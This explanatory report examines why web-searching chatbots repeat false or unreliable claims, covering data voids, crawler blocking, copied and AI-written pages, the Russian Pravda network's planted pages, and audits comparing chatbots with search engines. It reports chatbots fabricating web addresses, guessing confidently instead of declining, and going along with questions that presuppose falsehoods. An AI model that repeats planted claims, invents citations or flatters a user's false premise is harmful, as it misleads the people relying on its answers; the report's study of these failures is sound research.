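For questions with short factual answers, more capable models can probably use the evidence they are given. The models Pandey tested failed most questions even when the answer was in the text they received, while GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions when it had the evidence. Those were different tests, but an experiment with company records shows the same contrast between two models on identical questions.

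*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses records created for an imaginary software company with 530 employees and 30 products. The 39,190 records include chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and code changes. A typical question asks for the employee numbers of everyone who wrote or reviewed a product's requirements document. To answer, a system must find the document, find colleagues' comments on it in chats and meetings, and then match the names to the staff list.

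The best search agent scored 33 out of 100. Choubey and colleagues then gave models all the records for the right product, an oracle test with the irrelevant records left in. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77, but Llama 3.1 405B scored only 18. They call retrieval the main bottleneck, which is a fair conclusion for a model like Gemini. But Llama scored lower with all the necessary records than the best agent did by searching for them. Llama has more than 50 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, so size alone doesn't make a model good at using evidence. Each product has around 1,300 records, though, and Llama might do much better with a single page.

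How well the strongest models use evidence still limits their accuracy when a task has many requirements. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the company Surge AI, gives models the full text of long professional documents, so retrieval can't be the problem. The models have to combine details from tables, charts and footnotes, and they pass a task only if they meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra passed 33.2% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%.

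The models could get these low scores even if they read most of what they were given correctly, because each task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 on about a third of the tasks. A 92% success rate would be excellent for a single fact but poor for a report in which every figure has to be right.

Greater knowledge doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing, either. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, after Claude Fable 5.2, but on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer.

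## Why do unreliable sources end up in answers when nobody planted them?

A chatbot that reports its sources accurately and adds nothing to them will still repeat a falsehood if every page it finds contains it. Some people publish false pages to cause this, but it also happens when nobody intends it. Reliable writers may not have covered the topic, or their publishers may have blocked the chatbot's crawler. The search system may also rank a poor page above a good one.

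### Topics with few reliable pages

The term "data void" comes from *Data Voids* (2018), a report by Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd. The term covers topics with little or no available data, as well as topics on which the data is "deeply problematic". They contrast "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving", which far fewer people search for. A data void does little harm until something prompts many people to search for the topic.

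*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five kinds of void in that report. One kind needs somebody to coin a new term and publish pages about it, but the others can arise by themselves, even if manipulators then exploit them. For example, after the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information. Writers may also abandon an old term that people still search for. Loaded questions, such as whether the Holocaust happened, can bring up deniers' pages if few reliable pages address the question in that form.

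The last kind depends on wording. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate sets of pages about the same scandal. The search words a chatbot chooses can therefore determine which set it reads, and one that tries both wordings has a better chance of noticing that the two sets disagree.

People using an ordinary search engine can see that the results are an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums. Guerra and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer hides these warning signs.

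Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR gives no figures for this finding. Topics that reliable outlets neglect may also be harder for other reasons, so the lack of reliable sources may not explain the whole difference. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. If nobody writes such an article, answers can therefore suffer both because a search can't find one and because the model never learned from one.

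Data voids can also mislead people who use ordinary search engines. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford describes an earlier study of people who looked up misinformation on Google. Searching helped them when Google returned reliable links, but could increase their belief in the misinformation when it didn't.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested what happens when someone fills an information void. It asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it published articles on them. It listed 33 major errors from before publication and six from after, and some of the later answers drew on its articles. Before publication, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all said that a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real. Afterwards, only Grok was still listed for a major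 error about that picture.

Full Fact's articles probably don't explain the whole change, since other outlets may have covered the same fakes in the meantime. Five of the six remaining errors repeated a mistake from before publication, even though a correction was now on the web. For example, two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was genuine. A data void can't explain these five errors. Either the search missed the correction or the model failed to use it.

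Information missing in one language may exist in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he had seen chatbots answer from the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. Using sources in another language can also lead to errors, as it seems to have done when chatbots answered Hindi news questions from English pages.

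Web search exposes a chatbot to topics with few reliable sources, where it might otherwise have declined to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests the ten leading chatbots with false claims from the news. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while their refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to web access and fewer refusals.

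In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and gave false answers to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, false answers would have risen from 18% to 26% of prompts, about half of the actual rise. The rest came from a higher error rate among the answers, although the prompts that chatbots used to refuse may have been harder. The chatbots also debunked more claims than before, 65% compared with 51%.

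### Reliable sites that block AI crawlers

Even when good pages exist, a chatbot may not have permission to read them. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may copy, though crawlers can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. According to Fast Company Middle East, the study checked more than 4,000 sites for 63 user agents, the names AI-related crawlers use to identify themselves, and sorted the sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

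Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites named 0.77. NewsGuard found the same pattern among the 500 news sites with the most engagement.

These figures probably overstate the effect on search answers, because many of the blocked crawlers only collect training data. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, a study by the marketing software firm BuzzStream, found that 62% of leading British and American news sites blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses for training. Fewer blocked the two OpenAI crawlers that serve live answers, with 49% blocking OAI-SearchBot and 40% blocking ChatGPT-User.

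Suppose a topic has ten pages on reputable sites and five on misinformation sites. If 49% of the reputable sites and 9% of the misinformation sites block the search crawler, the crawler can copy about five pages of each kind. The reputable share falls from two-thirds to about half, even though nobody has added or changed a page. This rough estimate combines two different samples of sites and assumes the crawler doesn't copy pages from sites that block it.

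Crawlers don't always comply when a website blocks them. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, often cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. The finding comes from Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, who put 100 hypothetical UK news queries to four AI tools.

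| Tool | Answers citing the BBC | Answers citing the Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini | 0% | 53% |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | not given |
| Perplexity | 36% | not given |

City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* gives the figures for ChatGPT, and IPPR's *Revealed*, a press release, gives the Guardian's share for Gemini. IPPR attributes the differences partly to the BBC's attempts to block AI companies and partly to the Guardian's licensing agreements with them.

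Publishers may find it harder to keep their pages out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* lists Googlebot, the crawler for Google's ordinary search engine, as the crawler for Google's live answers too. A publisher that blocked it would risk disappearing from search results as well, which may be why the BBC appeared so often in AI Overviews.

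IPPR's results show that chatbots miss good sources, but they don't show that bad sources take their place. IPPR's headline finding was that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. But ChatGPT didn't cite the BBC at all, so any outlet it cited even once came out ahead. Other outlets can often supply the same facts, as they seem to have done for Claude in the news test. A blocked local newspaper would be harder to replace, because it may be the only outlet that covered the story.

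The tools also relied heavily on a few outlets. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms* (Nielsen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the same data using the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of each outlet's share. A mistake by a tool's most-cited outlet could therefore reach a large share of that tool's answers.

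### Old pages, copies and AI-written text

A search system can rank a bad page above excellent ones in its index, because relevance and popularity are different from accuracy. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers, according to *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's misinformation journal. The satire matches a question about bees in computers almost perfectly, and few serious pages cover the topic.

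A more ordinary cause is old pages that stay online after the facts change. The charity Full Fact spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and that several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Popularity may contribute to the second error. England has far more people than Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, so a query that names no nation may well bring up mostly English pages. But the model could also have asked where the user lived, or mentioned that the rules differ.

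Ranking newer pages higher would help with outdated information such as the county's landfill fee, but it can make answers about breaking news worse. Guerra and colleagues note that search engines' preference for recent content can rank false claims higher in the hours before reliable reports appear.

Copies create a different problem, because they can look like independent confirmation. Suppose that three websites all say that the landfill charges $15 for a mattress. Let *r* be how many times likelier a website is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. For *n* websites that each checked the fee separately, the odds that the claim is true are:

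$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid n\ \text{sites})}{P(\text{false}\mid n\ \text{sites})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times r^{\,n}$$

If the odds start even and *r* = 3, three separate checks raise them to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If two of the sites copied the third, there was only one check, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A model that counts pages without checking whether they share a source will be far too confident when they do.

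Chatbots often cite copies of news articles. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review's account of the test, says that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions. The Decoder adds that Perplexity frequently did this with Texas Tribune articles, and that tools often sent users to sites such as Yahoo News. An authorised copy is usually as accurate as the original on the day it appears, but it may keep an error that the original publisher later corrects. It also makes one report look like several.

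AI makes it easy to copy information into new pages, whose later dates can mislead a model that compares dates. Suppose a website owner, with no intent to deceive, asks a chatbot for a guide to local waste disposal. The chatbot finds the old $15 page, and the owner publishes its answer under the heading "Updated for autumn 2026". Once a search engine indexes the new page, the next chatbot finds two pages that agree on the wrong $15 fee, one of them more recent than the county's July fee schedule.

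It is less clear how common such chains are. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) asserts that the top results for many news queries are AI-generated rewrites of other AI-generated rewrites. It doesn't measure this, so the claim is a reason to check where search results come from but can't show how many are affected.

### Bad sources and misreported good ones

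When a chatbot cites a source for a false statement, the source may be wrong, or the chatbot may have misreported it. Better source selection would prevent only the first kind of error. Chatbots also misreport sources that most people would consider good, such as the BBC. Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’* reports that in a 2025 BBC study, 19% of the answers citing BBC content contained factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Gemini misrepresented the BBC's reporting on health advice to smokers, and Perplexity added emotive wording about the Middle East that was not in the BBC articles it cited.

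Some errors in that study could have either cause. For example, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister after he had lost office. It may have read an old page, or ignored the search results and answered from memory.

The Tow Center tested a narrower skill, identifying where a piece of text came from. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in total. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the pages were easy to find.

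According to The Decoder, Grok 3 and Gemini gave nonexistent web addresses in more than half of cases. An address that doesn't exist can't come from a bad source, so the error comes from the model. The tools also rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than the free ones did.

Licensing did not reliably help. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten articles from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the newspaper's owner, Hearst, had an agreement with OpenAI. The test is better evidence of the kinds of failure that occur than of how common they are today, because few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt and these tools are well over a year old.

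Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured both kinds of error in the same answers. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters, and put each claim to four chat assistants in six ways, half of which were worded as if the user already believed the claim. They rated the credibility of the cited websites, mostly with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, and used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement.

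| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Rated sources with low credibility | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that some cited source supports | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Statements that a low-credibility source supports | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

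On these topics, unsupported statements were much more common than statements based on a low-credibility source. For GPT-5, 15.5% of statements weren't supported by any cited page, while 1.4% were supported by a low-credibility page.

An unsupported statement in that comparison may still be true. The checking model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, was given only five short extracts from the cited pages for each statement, so it may have missed support elsewhere. A website's rating is also only a rough guide to any one of its pages, and many sites had no rating.

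The choice of claims also made bad sources less likely to appear. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, so reliable pages were available, and nearly 90% of the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. Results were worse where good pages are harder to find. A credible source supported 81–87% of the statements about health, depending on the assistant, but only 53–67% of those about local matters. Answers about the war in Ukraine included about 130 citations of disinformation sites, most of them tied to Russian propaganda.

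A model that cites more pages is more likely to cite an unreliable one. GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources per conversation as Perplexity, which helps explain why four times as many of its conversations included a disinformation site. In the answers where Qwen Chat cited low-credibility sources, those sources supported around 60% of the statements.

A model's reasoning may affect which sources it uses. ChatGPT automatically switched GPT-5 to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 0.4% of the rated sources had low credibility, compared with 2.2% in the other conversations. The switch wasn't random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the share of low-credibility sources was lower in thinking mode on all five topics.

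NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found a similar problem in Google's AI Overviews, where the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages and can run related searches that go beyond the user's question. That might explain why a true statement has no matching citation, but readers still can't check it.

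Studies that combine bad sources and false statements in one score can make answers look less accurate than they are. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or the choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed even though they had no factual errors.

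## Can publishing false pages change what chatbots say?

A false page can change a chatbot's answer if a search returns it and few reliable pages cover the same claim. Researchers have documented this many times with Russian propaganda. They have found much less evidence that a government can change what chatbots say about well-known events by flooding the web with false pages.

### How a planted page reaches an answer

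A planted document is a page that someone publishes so that AI systems will retrieve it and repeat its claim. It can affect answers through training or retrieval. In training, a developer's crawler copies the page into the text that a future model learns from, and the false claim becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge. In retrieval, a search returns the page when a user asks a question, whether or not the claim was in the model's training data.

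A single page is a tiny part of the text a model is trained on, but it can affect a chatbot that searches the web if it ranks well for just one question. Its influence through search is easier to stop, because a search company can remove the page from its index, while a developer can't simply delete a claim from a trained model.

Counting false answers doesn't show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or retrieved it from the web. A working link to a planted page is good evidence of retrieval, and dates can help too. On March 6, 2025, for example, NewsGuard published a chatbot's answer claiming that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The answer cited an article dated February 20. A model could hardly have learned the claim in training and reached the public within two weeks, so the chatbot must have retrieved it. Researchers would have to switch search off to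 detect claims learned in training. The main audits of Russian propaganda in chatbots left search available, so their results are mostly about retrieval.

Chatbots may also give false answers without any planted page. If a user asks why Ukraine's president banned Truth Social, Trump's social media platform, the question contains a falsehood, and a model that tends to agree with users can make up a reason. A good control would be to ask similar questions about invented claims that nobody has published. If chatbots agreed with those claims as often as with the planted ones, the planted pages would have made no difference.

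Some developers try to keep false pages out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about an open language model, reports that the model's developers excluded the domains of a large Russian propaganda network. They believe they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. The exclusion was a precaution and doesn't show that the network had affected other models.

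The better evidence for a training effect concerns governments that control much of what people publish in a language. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. This fits a training effect, because a model learns a language from the text available in it. But a government that controls a country's media has far more influence over that text than a group of obscure websites does.

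### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant false pages is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network began in April 2022 and that the French government agency Viginum traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

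The American Sunlight Project inferred from this huge output and tiny audience that the network was probably writing for machines, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a propaganda network that had failed to attract readers would look much the same. There is more direct evidence elsewhere. International Intrigue's newsletter article *how to poison a chatbot* cites a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit. The documents describe creating 200,000 German web pages, optimised for search engines, to manipulate the sources that AI systems use.

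In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

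NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western chatbots, but its own figures directly link Pravda pages to only some of the false answers. About 151 answers were false, and 56 answers linked to a Pravda story containing a false claim. Even if all 56 were false, they would make up 37% of the false answers, and some may not have been, because chatbots sometimes cited Pravda while debunking a claim. Two of the ten chatbots don't cite sources, which explains some of the gap. The network also copies its claims from other Russian outlets, so a chatbot could have found them there. In total, the chatbots cited 92 of the millions of articles the network had published.

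The wording of the prompts matters at least as much. Two-thirds of them either presupposed the falsehood or asked for misinformation outright, and the 33% is an average over these and the neutral questions. If the neutral questions had produced false answers 10% of the time, the other prompts would have had to produce them about 45% of the time to give the same average. NewsGuard also counted an answer as false if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

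NewsGuard defends this design in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. Some people ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and some want help with propaganda, so a test with only neutral questions would miss real uses. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but not to average their results with those from neutral questions, because a person who asks for a propaganda article and gets one hasn't been misled by a search engine.

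When NewsGuard tested claims from the network again in May, the chatbots failed 24% of the time, counting both false answers and non-answers (*May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2025). The equivalent figure for March was 52%. If the two sets of claims were about equally hard, the failure rate more than halved in two months.

Some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda's websites by then, but this didn't always stop them from repeating Russian falsehoods. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), an article by a NewsGuard editor, reports that these chatbots cited other unreliable sites for the claims instead. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's sites but later used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

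### Deliberate seeding or a lack of good pages?

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's misinformation journal, tested whether chatbots cite the Pravda network because of grooming or because of data voids. The researchers expected grooming to make Pravda's pages turn up in answers to all kinds of questions about its claims, and data voids to make them turn up mainly when the question was obscure.

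On April 22, 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions from Manchester and Bern. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, for a total of 416 answers. Three of the questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit. The other five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

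| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The other 30 debunked the claim or cast doubt on it, although ten of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of successful grooming and that data voids better explain the citations.

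The study collected 416 answers, but they represent fewer separate cases. All 34 citations of Pravda came from five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of them. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three of these questions. Five different obscure questions could have given quite different totals.

The Pravda citations and the false answers also came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini never cited Pravda, but it gave 14 of the 21 false answers. Data voids may explain why Copilot cited Pravda, but they don't clearly explain why Gemini was wrong. Gemini may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that the model made up the claims, though they consider it unlikely because several chatbots supported the same ones.

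Several differences probably help explain why this study found 5% false answers and NewsGuard found 33%. All 13 of the study's questions were neutral. For example, the researchers asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", while NewsGuard also asked why he had banned it. The study's four chatbots didn't include Pi or Perplexity, which did worst in a later NewsGuard audit. Timing probably mattered too. NewsGuard's report debunked the five claims the researchers borrowed from it and had been online for almost seven weeks when they ran their test, so a chatbot that searched for one of those claims could find the correction.

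The contrast between grooming and data voids is also less sharp than the study's title implies. The results are good evidence that publishing an enormous number of pages doesn't get them into answers about well-covered events. But a planted page can work because nobody else has written about the topic. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot, Jepp Hansen, and reported that he had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. Sadeghi notes that the name had previously been associated online only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Several chatbots repeated the story, which had been deliberately planted in a data void.

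Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda doesn't seem to target data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the topic. But a network that publishes millions of pages will fill many data voids even if it isn't targeting them.

Chatbots do much worse when researchers test only claims of this kind. GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, October 2026). Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

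These figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude quoted Russia's defence ministry but added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral, in one answer, answered yes. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. The two models repeated claims at about the same rate, so the difference in how often they endorsed them probably reflects how each model handles doubtful sources. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question also varied, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

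GDI also tried blocking 191 websites from Claude's search results. The block reduced the number of matched answers in which those sites appeared from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything. The test is small, but it suggests that removing known propaganda sites doesn't fill a data void. The model may find the same claim on an unlisted site, or accept it because nothing contradicts it.

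Studies can easily confuse training with retrieval, as work on a different Russian operation shows. For *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine tested five leading models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an influence operation under EU sanctions. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning about the source. The remaining 52% debunked the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary.

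Miller and colleagues attribute the findings to manipulated search results. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile but detailed blog post, objects that they never checked whether the models were instead reproducing material from their training data. The answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links, so retrieval must have played some part, but the links don't show how many of the false answers depended on it.

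The blog's criticism of the evidence for intent is stronger. Of the operation's pages that Miller and colleagues audited, 98% let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, which they treated as a sign that the operation was targeting AI systems. The blog points out that a standard WordPress plugin creates the same setting automatically, and that Demos's own page announcing the report has it too.

### More answers and more false answers

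As chatbots gained web search in the year to August 2025, they went from leaving 31% of NewsGuard's prompts unanswered to answering all of them, while their false answers rose from 18% to 35% of prompts. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) calls this a structural trade-off.

Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) also gives a combined failure rate that treats the two as equally bad, and this fell from 49% to 35%. If a false answer instead does *w* times as much harm as a non-answer, the total harm per 100 prompts was 31 + 18*w* in 2024 and 35*w* in 2025. The chatbots therefore got worse if *w* is above about 1.8 and improved if it is below. For a claim that might affect someone's vote or medical treatment, *w* could be much higher.

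The trade-off varied by chatbot. Perplexity's rate of false answers rose from 0% to 47%, and Gemini's from 7% to 17%. Claude stayed at 10% and Mistral's chatbot at 37%. Each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% is three answers and Perplexity's 47% is fourteen. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that a chatbot can answer every question about the news without repeating many more falsehoods.

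The size of the year's increase is less certain, because NewsGuard picks new false claims for each audit and some are harder than others. False answers made up 28% of the total in June 2025, 20% in July and 35% in August. The 15-point rise in August is nearly as large as the 17-point rise over the whole year. If NewsGuard had published its one-year comparison a month earlier, using the results in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), it would have reported almost no increase. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

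These audits also include falsehoods that nobody planted for chatbots to find. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that the most repeated false claim in June 2025 was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Six of 11 chatbots repeated it. The Telegraph, a British newspaper, and News.com.au, an Australian news site, had spread the claim. NewsGuard rates News.com.au 100 out of 100 for trustworthiness, so blocking low-rated sites would not have removed its article from the chatbots' search results.

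NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots repeat falsehoods. It sells its data on sources and false claims to AI companies as guardrails for their models, and Sadeghi's article promotes one such product, FAILSafe. Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts for the March audit. NewsGuard says it supplies prompts to researchers who ask, but warns that repeating an audit weeks later will give different results because corrections will have appeared by then. That is probably true, but it also means others can't easily check the original figures.

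### Chatbots compared with search engines

These audits don't show whether people would do better with an ordinary search engine, which can also return planted pages. NPR and NewsGuard tested this in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude), all with web access, and to four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show with their results.

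NPR's journalists, not NewsGuard's, judged the answers. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically.

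The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR found that they left narratives entirely unchallenged less often than search results did. The standard for search engines was lenient, since one good link was enough to pass even if the user never clicked on it.

The AI summaries debunked the narratives in most cases, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were the best of the three and debunked most of the narratives. Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so this result is based on fewer than 15 summaries. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

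In most cases, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably didn't come from avoiding propaganda sites. Part of it seems to come from how the models evaluated the pages they retrieved. When the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Someone reading a list of links has to make that judgment alone. A chatbot can also run several searches and find a correction that isn't on the first page of results, which also depends partly on the model.

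The gap between chatbots and summaries supports the same conclusion. Microsoft owns both Copilot and Bing, and Google owns both Gemini and AI Overviews, so each pair may well draw on much the same index. If so, the gap comes from how each product searches and the model that writes the answer.

The sources still mattered despite Claude's good judgment. Its failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. Those sites may have caused the failures, or the narratives Claude failed on may have had both more propaganda and fewer corrections.

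Some of the muddled answers gave the right warning too late. The researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Because the answer included this warning but still presented the claim as the magazine's reporting, a better search alone might not have fixed it.

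Chatbots debunked three-quarters of the narratives in NPR's test but repeated about 70% of the claims in GDI's. The choice of claims probably explains most of the difference. NPR used stories that had already spread on both websites and social media, where journalists and fact-checkers were likely to notice them, while GDI looked for claims that mainstream outlets had ignored. GDI also counted a claim as repeated even if the model added a warning.

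### Selling products through chatbots

Businesses have the same incentive as propagandists to influence what chatbots retrieve, and there are many more businesses. Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for making AI systems more likely to retrieve, cite or summarise a page. Miller counts more than 50 companies that offer GEO and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034.

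Much of the work people do to influence chatbots' answers is harmless. For example, a county that puts its landfill fees on a plain, readable page helps chatbots give the right answer. This work becomes manipulation when a firm publishes false claims about itself or sets up seemingly independent pages that recommend it. Miller and colleagues describe propagandists using linked websites to make one source look like many, and a company could do the same.

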